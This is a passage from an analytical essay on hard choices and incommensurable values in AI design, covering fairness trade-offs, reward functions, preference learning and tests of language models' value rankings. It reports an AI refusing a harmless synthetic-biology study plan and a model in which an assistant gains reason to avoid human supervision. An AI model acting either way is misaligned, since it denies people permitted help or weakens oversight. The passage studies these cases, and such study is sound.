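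Amazon extended the pause in May 2021 without saying why or for how long, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. The company says it has kept to the pause, but a former employee claimed in a British lawsuit that it sold the technology to police in the UK, as Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported in 2024. The pause covers only the police. In November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relayed a report in The Guardian that the Israeli army had put 3.5 million photographs on Amazon's cloud platform.

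Other American police forces have kept using facial recognition. The ACLU sued over two wrongful arrests in 2026, one in Florida and one in Maryland (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). In September, members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring such systems and make some state grants conditional on states passing similar bans. Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis already have bans (Ban the Scan, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*). Milwaukee's police have also stopped using the technology, but cases involving its past use are still in the system (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice*), so the decision to stop came too late to give those defendants a way out.

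Raising the threshold would not satisfy all the critics. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that the technology is too dangerous even if fully accurate. If that is right, more accurate software might make things worse by making surveillance more effective.

### Parity in value sensitive design

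Other writers have added parity to existing design methods, such as value sensitive design. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed this method to take account of human values throughout a project. Designers analyse which values are at stake, study the people affected and examine what the technology can do. This reveals many conflicts between values, but critics complain that the method includes no way to resolve them.

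Designers have tried several remedies for value conflicts. One is to survey stakeholders for "value dams", features that even a small group strongly opposes, and "value flows", features that many people want for reasons of value. On a platform for sharing computer code, users objected to a record of their searches but wanted to know how often people used each contribution, so the designers recorded use but not who searched. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel suggests looking for an innovation that removes the conflict, or reinterpreting the values involved. Biofuels, for example, reduce greenhouse gases but can compete with food crops. If designers can't avoid that competition for now, they might reinterpret the goal as competing as little as possible.

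A 2022 proposal uses parity to handle the conflicts that remain. Suppose one nuclear reactor scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, while another scores 3 and 9. If a security score of 3 is unacceptable, the first reactor should be chosen. If both reactors are acceptable and nothing ranks them, the proposal treats them as on a par. A committee can then commit to sustainability, perhaps because it values a green identity, and this commitment gives it a will-based reason to choose the second reactor. What most stakeholders prefer isn't automatically right, but when two acceptable designs are on a par, following their preferences is similarly a way to express a shared commitment.

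The proposal uses parity more narrowly than Dobbe and colleagues do. Designers first rule out unacceptable options and may look for an innovation, so they don't treat every conflict as a hard choice. But its step from the lack of an exchange rate to parity is too quick, because the committee might still judge that the second reactor's gain in sustainability is worth the loss of security. The proposal also rejects equality because the two reactors aren't completely interchangeable, but Chang's example of the two flavoured coffees counts against requiring this of equally good options. The committee should use the small-improvement test instead.

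It is also hard to say who should make the commitment. The proposal's rule of thumb is that the people affected by a decision should be the ones who commit. For a social media feed that could show either more opposing opinions or more agreeable ones, those people might be the company, each user or the whole public, depending on how far the effects reach. Each user could choose a setting for the feed, but people who live near the reactors can't each make their own choice, and those who care most about security will bear the risk of someone else's commitment to sustainability. Chang has suggested a link between group commitments and deliberative democracy, but that leaves open what a group owes to members who voted the other way.

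### Fairness measures that conflict

Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, imagine a technology company hiring an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist from industry. Software ranks Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because he has published one more paper. Whether it could also rank Alex against Connie depends on one's view of value. If there is a hidden ranking, good enough software might find it. If Alex and Connie are on a par, the software should leave them unranked. It can't do that by giving each candidate a single score, for the same reason that the hospital's points system missed a hard choice. On Hsieh's view, the software should sort candidates into groups and treat everyone in the top group as equally good.

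The difference has legal consequences. In Finland, an employer may choose someone from an underrepresented group when the candidates have "roughly the same qualifications". Sahlgren and Laitinen note that if this means parity, the employer never has to hire a worse candidate. But parity is an awkward reading of the law. Bill and Alex have the same kind of career, so if Alex has one more paper, he is better qualified and they are not on a par, yet most people would still call their qualifications roughly the same. This case fits more easily with Hsieh's groups, although somebody has to decide how wide each group should be.

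They also examine three ways of adjusting hiring software to help an underrepresented group: setting a lower passing score for that group, using a separate model for it, and changing a narrow fail to a pass. They argue that the first two break the condition that everyone faces the same assessment. The third comes closest to the law's intent, but it doesn't help when two candidates have passed and there is only one job.

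Developers face a different problem when they have to choose a measure of fairness. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second are suitable. The software shortlists 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it shortlists 40 suitable people and 5 unsuitable ones, so 89% of the shortlist is suitable. In the second it shortlists 16 suitable people and 8 unsuitable ones, so only 67% is suitable.

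In general, let p be the proportion of a group that is suitable, t the share of suitable people whom the software shortlists and f the share of unsuitable people whom it shortlists. The proportion of the shortlist that is suitable is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If t and f are the same for both groups but p is not, the two shortlists can be equally reliable only if the software shortlists no unsuitable people, so that f is zero, or no suitable people. To make the second shortlist as reliable as the first without losing any suitable people, the software would have to shortlist only 2 unsuitable people from the second group instead of 8. An unsuitable applicant from that group would then have a 2.5% chance of an interview, compared with 10% in the first group. So we can make the shortlists equally reliable or the error rates equal, but not both.

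Some writers conclude that the choice between such measures is a hard one. Sahlgren and Laitinen report that Bryce Goodman considers some of the alternatives to be on a par with respect to fairness, so developers have to commit to one. Sahlgren and Laitinen object that treating every trade-off this way rules out the possibility that a reason favours one side. For example, someone may think that fairness itself requires the measure that does most for the people who are worst off. If so, that is a reason to choose it whether or not anyone commits to it.

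The objection is a good one because the arithmetic shows only that the measures conflict, not that neither is better. What the software is used for can give a reason to prefer one. If it helps to choose whom to interview, shortlisting an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour of the company's time, but overlooking a suitable one may deprive that person of a job. If it compares faces for the police, a false match may put an innocent person in jail, so unequal rates of false matches are especially serious. Someone who weighed the measures without knowing what the software was for could easily mistake a lack of information for parity.

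Sahlgren and Laitinen add that some of these conflicts depend on present circumstances. If fewer people in the second group are suitable because they had worse schools, better schools could eventually let the same software satisfy both measures. A company that commits to one measure today may therefore need to reconsider it later, and should not take the conflict as proof that fairness is impossible.

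The same caution applies to the dilemmas that Dobbe and colleagues list. Leaving out home addresses and including them both have drawbacks, but that doesn't mean the two designs are on a par. The hospital might find a third design that avoids both drawbacks, or a reason that clearly favours one side. It might also find, after a small-improvement test, that it does face a hard choice. The framework is good at prompting developers to ask about such conflicts, but less useful for telling which of them are hard choices.

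The framework also needs testing. Dobbe and colleagues call it a "conceptual depiction" and leave it to future work to show what these practices would look like in particular fields. They describe no project in which a team used it, and they applied the earlier version to Rekognition only after the dispute. One test would give several teams similar projects, ask half to use the framework, and compare the conflicts each team found before launch with the complaints people made afterwards. If the teams using the framework held more meetings but faced the same complaints, the extra work would be hard to justify.

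## What is lost when several values are put into one objective function?

Once a team has settled which values matter, it has to give the computer something to optimise. This is usually an objective function, a formula that gives every option a single number for the software to maximise or minimise. Scalarisation means combining an option's scores on several values into that number. Most teams multiply each score by a weight and add the results, so an option that scores x on one value and y on another gets a total of wx + (1 − w)y, where w is the weight on the first value.

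Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a typical case, a self-driving car whose planning software repeatedly compares possible paths. The software scores each path with a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, staying in lane and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the resulting weights reflect a defensible view of how much risk a pedestrian should bear so that a passenger gets home sooner.

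A formula that gives every path a single score can't represent a hard choice, because for any two paths, either one score is higher or the two are equal. Its rankings therefore satisfy completeness, whatever the engineers think about the trade-offs. Multiplying the scores for each value instead of adding them, or counting only the lowest, doesn't change this, because the result is still one number.

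### What a reward function requires

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of such a number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for this to be true. They consider preferences between possible histories of a system, and between gambles on those histories, and list five axioms:

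1. Completeness: a person's preferences have no gaps.
2. Transitivity: her preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change her preference between them.
4. Continuity: if she ranks a banana between an apple and chocolate, some gamble on the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

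They proved that a reward function that depends only on the latest step can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms. The value of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for step t and u(h) is the value of h.

The theorem shows what a designer assumes by writing down a reward function. It doesn't show that people's goals are complete, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, citing Chang. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts Sutton's hypothesis can encode only goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. This is true even if "incommensurable" means lacking a common unit, because the theorem fixes the reward function except for the choice of unit, as with lengths. A taxi's reward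 function, for example, determines exactly how many minutes' delay the taxi will accept to avoid a given risk of a crash.

The other axioms also exclude some goals. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than one emergency stop a day. A calm driving plan earns £100 a day with no emergency stops, and a rushed plan earns £200 with two, so the company prefers the calm plan. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning, and on heads the taxi follows an off-peak plan that earns £50 with no emergency stops. With the coin toss, the calm plan averages £75 and no emergency stops, while the rushed plan averages £125 and one. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with the rushed plan. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward function can represent the company's goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar but more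 abstract example.

### Four ways of allocating livers

Wang's other main case is the allocation of livers from deceased donors. If hospitals share livers over a wider area, the sickest patients have a better chance of getting one wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US records to simulate hundreds of possible policies, and compared them on total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once someone has set that penalty, the policy produces a definite ranking of patients for every liver, so any hard choice is between policies and comes before a particular liver is available.

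Suppose a simulation scores four policies out of ten on saving lives and on equal access. The last three columns of the table show each policy's total when the weight on saving lives is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

| Policy | Lives | Access | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| A+ | 8.2 | 3 | 5.08 | 5.60 | 6.12 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.80 | 5.50 | 5.20 |
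| C | 9 | 6 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 7.80 |

With equal weights, A and B get the same score, and the small improvement in A+ gives it a higher score than B. Software that used these weights would treat A and B as equally good.

But suppose the experts responsible think that any weight on lives from 0.4 to 0.6 is defensible and none is more correct than the others. A beats B only if the weight is above 0.5, and A+ beats B only if it is above about 0.49. A therefore beats B at some defensible weights but not at others, and the same is true of A+, so the improvement doesn't settle the choice, as in other hard choices. C beats B at every defensible weight, even though B provides more equal access, so the experts can be confident that C is better than B without agreeing on an exchange rate.

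A designer can't reliably detect hard choices by looking for totals that are close together. At equal weights, A+ differs from both A and B by only 0.1, but choosing between A+ and A is easy because A+ saves more lives and provides the same access.

Choosing by weighted sum can also exclude compromises. Suppose C is unworkable and someone proposes policy D, which scores 6 for lives and 4.8 for access. B has a higher total than D whenever the weight on lives is below about 0.52, and A has a higher total than D whenever it is above about 0.47, so D never comes first, whatever the weights. But someone who wants to avoid a low score on either value could reasonably choose D, because its lower score is 4.8, compared with 3 for A and 4 for B.

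### What a Pareto front leaves out

Pareto methods don't need weights. They discard any option if an alternative is better on at least one objective and worse on none. The remaining options form the Pareto front. If A and B are the only policies, both are on the front. Adding A+ removes A, and adding C then removes A+, because C is better than A+ on both values. B stays on the front even though C ranks above it under every defensible weight.

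Bertsimas and colleagues used this method to rule out inferior policies and left the final choice to policymakers. Wang doesn't object to that, but points out that we learn little about options from knowing they are on the Pareto front. If cake counts as a good, then preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal, though the choice between them is easy. Equally good options can be Pareto-optimal too. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, yet both bundles are Pareto-optimal because neither has more of both fruits.

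Scalarisation turns every hard choice into a tie or a preference, and a Pareto front doesn't separate hard choices from either. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. Measuring how undecided a system is doesn't solve it, because a system may give two actions equal probability when they are equally good or when it lacks information about them.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related criticism that Pareto methods only postpone the comparison between values. A system that has to act must still choose one option from the Pareto front, by using hidden weights, picking arbitrarily or asking a person. A single choice reveals little about any hidden weights, since choosing A over B is consistent with every weight on lives above 0.5. But if the system makes thousands of such choices and some weight is consistent with them all, the choices will determine that weight quite precisely.

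Wang thinks software can still be useful despite the Identification Problem. People have long let ordinary programs make decisions without expecting them to recognise hard choices. The problem matters more for AI agents because they often have a wider range of tasks and less supervision. It also comes from particular designs rather than from computers in general, since a program can easily compare two options under several sets of weights.

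### An agent with several sets of weights

Drawing on Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of permissible orderings, Wang proposes an agent that contains several reward functions, each with slightly different weights. If every function ranks the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every function ranks the options as tied, the agent is indifferent. If the rankings differ, the agent treats the choice as hard.

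With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, such an agent gives the right answers about the liver policies. It prefers C to B and A+ to A, and it finds B hard to compare with either A or A+. It has to compare the options under one set of weights at a time. A's total ranges from 5 to 6 and A+'s from 5.08 to 6.12, so the ranges overlap even though A+ has the higher total under every set of weights. Because the agent doesn't compare ranges, Chang's proof against representing an option's value as a range doesn't apply to this design.

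Wang expects the agent to be slower and more expensive than one with a single reward function. But with two values and a weighted sum, comparing options across a range of weights takes little extra computation. The gap between two options' totals changes linearly with the weight, so if C beats B at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it beats B at every weight in between. With more values, the designer has to check every corner of the range of permissible weights, and there may be many corners.

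A designer might want to relax the rule so that a large majority of the reward functions is enough. One of Hájek and Rabinowicz's examples shows why this is risky. Suppose three reward functions rank options 1 to 4 as follows, from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three functions rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. An agent that followed the majority would swap 1 for 2, then 2 for 3, then 3 for 4, ending with an option that all three functions rank below the one it started with. With a longer list of options, this can happen even if the agent requires a majority of 99%. It can happen when the functions are weighted sums of three values but not of two, because with two values the function with the middle weight is always in the majority.

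The range of weights also has exact limits. Suppose A's score for lives falls while its score for access stays at 3. The choice between A and B remains hard until the score for lives reaches 6.67, and below that B is better under every permissible weight. If the range ended at 0.61 instead of 0.6, the change would come at 6.56. Hardly anyone believes that hard choices have such exact boundaries. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow the set of permissible orderings to be fuzzy, so there may be no definite point where hard choices begin, but a programmer would have to describe the fuzziness with more exact numbers. For many purposes this may not matter. A designer who can't justify a weight of exactly 0.5 may still be able to show that 0.45 and 0.55 are both reasonable, which is enough reason to warn people about A and B.

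A more serious difficulty is that each value needs a scale. If the simulation marked access out of 20 instead of 10, A would score 8 and 6, and B would score 4 and 14. Every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would then favour B, and the choice would no longer be hard. The designer could correct this by changing the weights to match the new scale. But if one report measures inequality between regions by the variance in access and another by its square root, the standard deviation, then in general no change of weights will make the totals agree. The two measures always rank policies in the same order, but the gaps between policies differ.

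The agent doesn't need an exact exchange rate between lives and access, but it still needs a unit for each. Chang doubted that even the pleasure of eating apple pie comes in such units. Hájek and Rabinowicz mention that people may permissibly differ about how well an option does on a single criterion, so a designer could include reward functions with different scales as well as different weights. These functions would rank options differently more often, and the agent would face more hard choices.

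The agent also cannot tell why its reward functions disagree. Like the hospital director's range of exchange rates, its sets of weights are consistent with vagueness as well as incommensurability. Someone who believes that one set of weights is correct, but doesn't know which, might also build the same agent. Wang contrasts the proposal with robust optimisation, a family of methods for finding options that do acceptably well whatever the true weights are. Unlike Wang's proposal, those methods assume that correct weights exist. This difference in the designers' beliefs need not change what the software calculates. The agent can separate hard choices from ties and clear preferences, but we can rule out uncertainty about the correct weights only by asking why the designers included those sets.

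### How a forced pick becomes a preference

Instead of choosing the weights themselves, developers often train a system on people's judgements. They show someone two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and store one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". They then train a reward model, which learns to give each answer a score r. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers answer x to answer y is

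1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The developers look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

People can use this formula without believing that human values lie on one scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a deliberately minimal model that is useful because it is simple to fit. But a record with only a chosen and a rejected answer can't show that someone was unable to rank the two. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds that people weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity when they choose, and that the record compresses these into one comparison.

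Suppose one answer is more useful and another protects someone's privacy better, and raters split evenly between them. The developers then correct a small mistake in the useful answer. 90% of raters prefer the corrected version to the original, but they still split evenly between the corrected version and the private answer. No set of scores fits all three results, because the even splits require all three answers to have the same score, while the 90% result requires the corrected version to score higher than the original. If a reward model is fitted to equally many comparisons of each kind, its scores imply that 64% of people prefer the corrected version to the private answer and 64% prefer the private answer to the original, although raters were evenly split on both. The scores also imply that only 76% prefer the corrected version to the original, rather than 90%.

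The same recorded choice can also have several explanations. Wang notes that someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the choice hard and picked arbitrarily, or found it hard at first and then formed a preference by thinking about it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes one way a rational person might respond when she has to pick. She combines the two values using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If her weight on lives is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, she will pick policy A over B half the time, A+ over B about 56% of the time, and C over B every time. Someone who assumes she has one fixed score for each policy will interpret the 56% as a slight preference for A+ and the other 44% as mistakes.

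This misreading could be dangerous. In the paper's model, an AI assistant can act on its own or defer to a person. If the assistant is certain what the person wants and regards her as prone to error, it does better by not deferring to her. Forcing her to pick between options she can't rank can therefore give the assistant a reason to avoid her supervision, even though she has made no mistakes. The problem disappears in the model if a rational person can report that two options are incomparable. The paper shows that her apparent errors are largest when the values conflict, so developers who asked the same question repeatedly might be able to spot some hard choices from the pattern of reversals.

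### Ties, refusals and incomparable answers

Many developers let raters say that two answers are about equally good, but often make little use of those judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had raters compare pairs of answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of the raters judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" judgements. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the cases in which people hesitate, which probably include most of the hard choices.

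Discarding ties does little harm if they are real ties. *RENEW* (2026) trained systems to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles, using comparisons between pairs of predictions. When two predictions were equally inaccurate, dropping the pair worked about as well as recording half a win for each, and neither approach was consistently better. This is not evidence about hard choices, because the predictions in these pairs tied exactly on accuracy, the only thing that mattered.

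*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also discards ties, and keeps only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. "Abstention" here means that a language model declines to answer a legal question, and the reward model favours this when the documents provided don't contain the answer. When they do, answers are compared in a fixed order, first on faithfulness to the documents, then on correctness, then on completeness. The reward model may therefore train a system to abstain, but it never has to weigh one value against another, because the first difference settles the comparison.

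*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets raters reject every answer they see. The reward model gives this "outside option" a score of zero, so an answer's score shows both whether it is acceptable and how it compares with the others. This is useful when all the answers are bad. But rejecting two answers is different from being unable to rank them, and a rater may find it hardest to choose when both are excellent.

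*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to record hard choices. Raters can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or the two are incomparable. Drago and colleagues note that developers usually throw away the incomparable pairs, although these show where objectives conflict.

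They also extend the Bradley–Terry formula to predict all four answers. With two values, let g and h be the differences between the first option's scores and the second's. Each answer gets a number:

- first better: (g + h)/2
- second better: −(g + h)/2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ|g − h|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its number. α and β reflect how readily the rater calls options equivalent or incomparable, and γ reflects how strongly she reacts to conflict between the values.

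Drago and colleagues describe two options as incomparable when neither is better on every objective. By that description, liver policies B and C would be incomparable, which is the confusion Wang warns against. Their formula, however, can pass the small-improvement test and still rank C above B. If α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 0.3, the most likely answer is "incomparable" for A and B (60%) and for A+ and B (61%), but "C is better" for C and B (58%).

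Such a model is harder to train. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, any formula that meets their basic requirements can leave training stuck on a solution that isn't the best. They found a way around this for two objectives. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores can fit the raters' answers equally well, so even unlimited data might not reveal how an option does on each value. Their results are mostly mathematical, illustrated with a small grid world. They still need to test whether real raters can use the label "incomparable" consistently.

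Extra flexibility can also make a reward model less accurate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers models that estimate each pair separately, which lets them represent circular preferences. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and such a model learns about each pair only from judgements of that pair. A model that gives each answer a single score can use all nine comparisons involving that answer. If people's preferences fit a single score, the simpler model makes smaller errors, and a system in training has fewer errors to exploit. But if their preferences have gaps, pooling the comparisons can spread the error instead, as it did with the useful and private answers.

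## What do AI systems do with hard choices, and who should settle them?

Researchers often test a finished language model much as developers trained it. They describe two options that serve different values and ask the model to pick one. The results show how consistently models choose, but much less about hard choices, because most of these tests don't let a model report that it can't rank the options.

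### Tests that allow only two answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to compare pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the models chose each event. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also chose more decisively, which the researchers interpret as a form of emerging completeness.

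Their evidence about cycles is stronger than their evidence about completeness, because someone can choose consistently between two options without being able to rank them. For example, a hospital director who can't rank two triage tools might always tick the cheaper one out of habit when a form makes her choose.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less order when they examined small sets of choices separately. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, with each violation breaking one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 of these sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking, whereas coin tosses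 would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven violations in one order and sixth in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severities and both orders, four of the five models had consistent and very similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These average rankings matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so their results may make the models' preferences look more settled than they are in any one conversation.

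Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be drawing on several rankings, as a person with several defensible exchange rates might. If a model picks one of its rankings at random for each question, then for any three options

P(x beats y) + P(y beats z) − P(x beats z) ≤ 1.

For example, a model that always ranks x above y and y above z must always rank x above z. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the full test, which includes other conditions like this. So these models did not usually behave like an agent that has several permissible sets of weights and picks one at random. The researchers had to switch off reasoning to read the probabilities of the models' first words, and models that reason before they answer may do better.

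Other tests have found steadier choices. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded clinical cases and gave each version to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times. The models' decisions changed sharply only when the new wording reversed what was at stake, for instance by making the patient prefer the other treatment. But the study excluded any case in which a model's initial answers were evenly split, and those cases are the most likely to involve a hard choice.

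*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports that eight models each gave the same answer to all five versions of a dilemma in 57% to 69% of cases. Five coin tosses would all match in about 6% of cases. At least three of five answers must agree when there are only two options, but the paper also treats this agreement as a sign of stable preferences.

Consistent models can still differ from people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models agreed with people when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect. When each patient had the stronger claim in some respects, most models often and systematically favoured the patient most people had not chosen.

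Some tests don't allow models to indicate that a choice is hard. The prompt in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) forbids a model to compromise or to claim that both options are important. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), where models were free to express no clear preference, some did so in more than half of their answers about trading fairness against privacy. They may have found the choice hard, treated the options as equally good or needed more information.

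### Could behaviour reveal a hard choice?

None of these designs includes a small-improvement test. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang argues that studying choices alone could never clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. Wang also doubts that a language model asked to compare Lisbon with Barcelona is choosing at all, since it isn't going on holiday, has no money to save, and is predicting what a person making that choice would write.

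The claim about equality seems too strong. Suppose a researcher has a model choose between descriptions of two triage tools, A and B, many times and in both orders, and it picks each half the time. It then picks an improved version, A+, over A in 90% of trials, but over B in only half. This is some evidence that A and B are not equally good by the model's standards, but it isn't conclusive, because the model's assessment of B might vary a lot between trials.

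Improving B as well would help to exclude that explanation. In the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their data, each option x has an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that x beats y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. Suppose A and B have the same average score, A+ beats A 90% of the time and B+ beats B 90% of the time. Then either A+ must beat B at least 90% of the time, or B+ must beat A at least that often. If B has the wider spread, B+ needs a large increase in its average score to beat B reliably, and an increase that large is more than enough to beat A. So if neither improvement settled the choice between A and B, this formula could not explain the results.

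But variation in the model's weights on accuracy and explanations could. If those weights shift slightly between trials, A+ will always beat A and B+ will always beat B, but each may still win only some of its trials against the other tool. We couldn't tell whether the model had one correct set of weights that it applied inconsistently or several that were equally defensible. Wang is right about this, but the same is true of people. The hospital director's choices wouldn't show whether A and B were on a par or "better" was vague.

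Wang's doubts about role-playing are a good reason not to rely on what a model writes about how hard it finds a choice. A model can describe a choice between careers as agonising because people have often described it that way. Researchers could check whether its words match its choices. If it calls a choice hard, it should still call it hard when one option is made slightly better, but not when that option is made enormously better.

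### Rules that leave room for judgement

Developers also write down principles for their models, and these often conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined two public datasets of paired answers that people had compared for safety. They used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or respecting human rights. In 15% to 20% of pairs, the principles conflicted, with at least one favouring each answer. In the rest, every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

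When principles conflict, somebody has to decide which should take priority, and Buyl and colleagues call this freedom to decide "discretion". Such a conflict need not be a hard choice. For someone with crushing chest pains, "take an aspirin" might seem more immediately helpful and "call an ambulance" safer, but hardly anyone would hesitate between them. Wang also objects that a conflict between principles shows only that neither option is better on every objective. Buyl and colleagues did let the models state no preference, but left those answers out of their measurements.

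They also found that people went against principles that all pointed the same way in 28.9% of such pairs in one collection and 14.4% in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that many of these apparently arbitrary choices are better described as misreading or ignoring the principles. GPT-4o, which judged what the principles required, may also have misread some of them. Its own choices almost never went against the principles by this measure, but only because they were compared with its own judgments.

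Training didn't reliably pass on people's priorities. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles by how often each one won a conflict. To compare two rankings, they counted how many of the 210 pairs of principles appeared in opposite orders. In the first collection, the reward models they trained on people's choices reversed 14% to 21% of the pairs. For the language models they then trained with those reward models, the figure was 44% to 71%. A random ranking would reverse about half.

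In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. They gave these requests to twelve models and scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models could compromise in a written answer, which a choice between "A" and "B" wouldn't allow, but they still diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

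Three of the twelve models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether replies from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with the 2025 specification. They judged all five replies non-compliant in 0.7% of cases where the five models largely agreed with one another, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. Some of these cases involved contradictory instructions. Models had to assume that users have good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, so both helping and refusing broke a rule when information could serve either research or an attack. The judges also often disagreed with one another, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

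This is useful evidence about where OpenAI's rules needed work, but not about which choices were hard. Two models can disagree even when each clearly favors one option. And a contradiction between two rules is a fault in the rules, which OpenAI could fix by stating which one takes priority, even without a good reason to prefer it.

A fixed priority can also have absurd results. If avoiding biological harm always came before being helpful, a model should refuse a student's question whenever refusing reduced that risk even slightly. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in which Claude 4 Opus, which had an extra filter for biological risks, refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology. Case-by-case judgement avoids such refusals, but how the model weighs harm against helpfulness then depends on what it learned in training.

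Anthropic once described a training method that did not rank its principles. According to a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, the model drew one principle from a list each time it revised an answer or judged which of two was better. Suppose fifteen principles bear on a pair of answers, ten favour the first, and each is equally likely to be drawn. The first answer will then win about two thirds of the time, and a reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula will score it about 0.69 higher. So the method sets an exchange rate between values, though nobody chose it, and the rate depends on how many principles the developers happened to write on each side. If they split one principle about privacy into three, privacy would count for more.

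*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) asks whether a model should refuse to answer when values conflict deeply, or let users set its priorities beforehand. Letting users decide works for choices that mainly affect them, such as how bluntly a model should criticise their poems. It works much less well for the request about the cloud, because a false promise would harm the board.

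### Flagging hard choices for people

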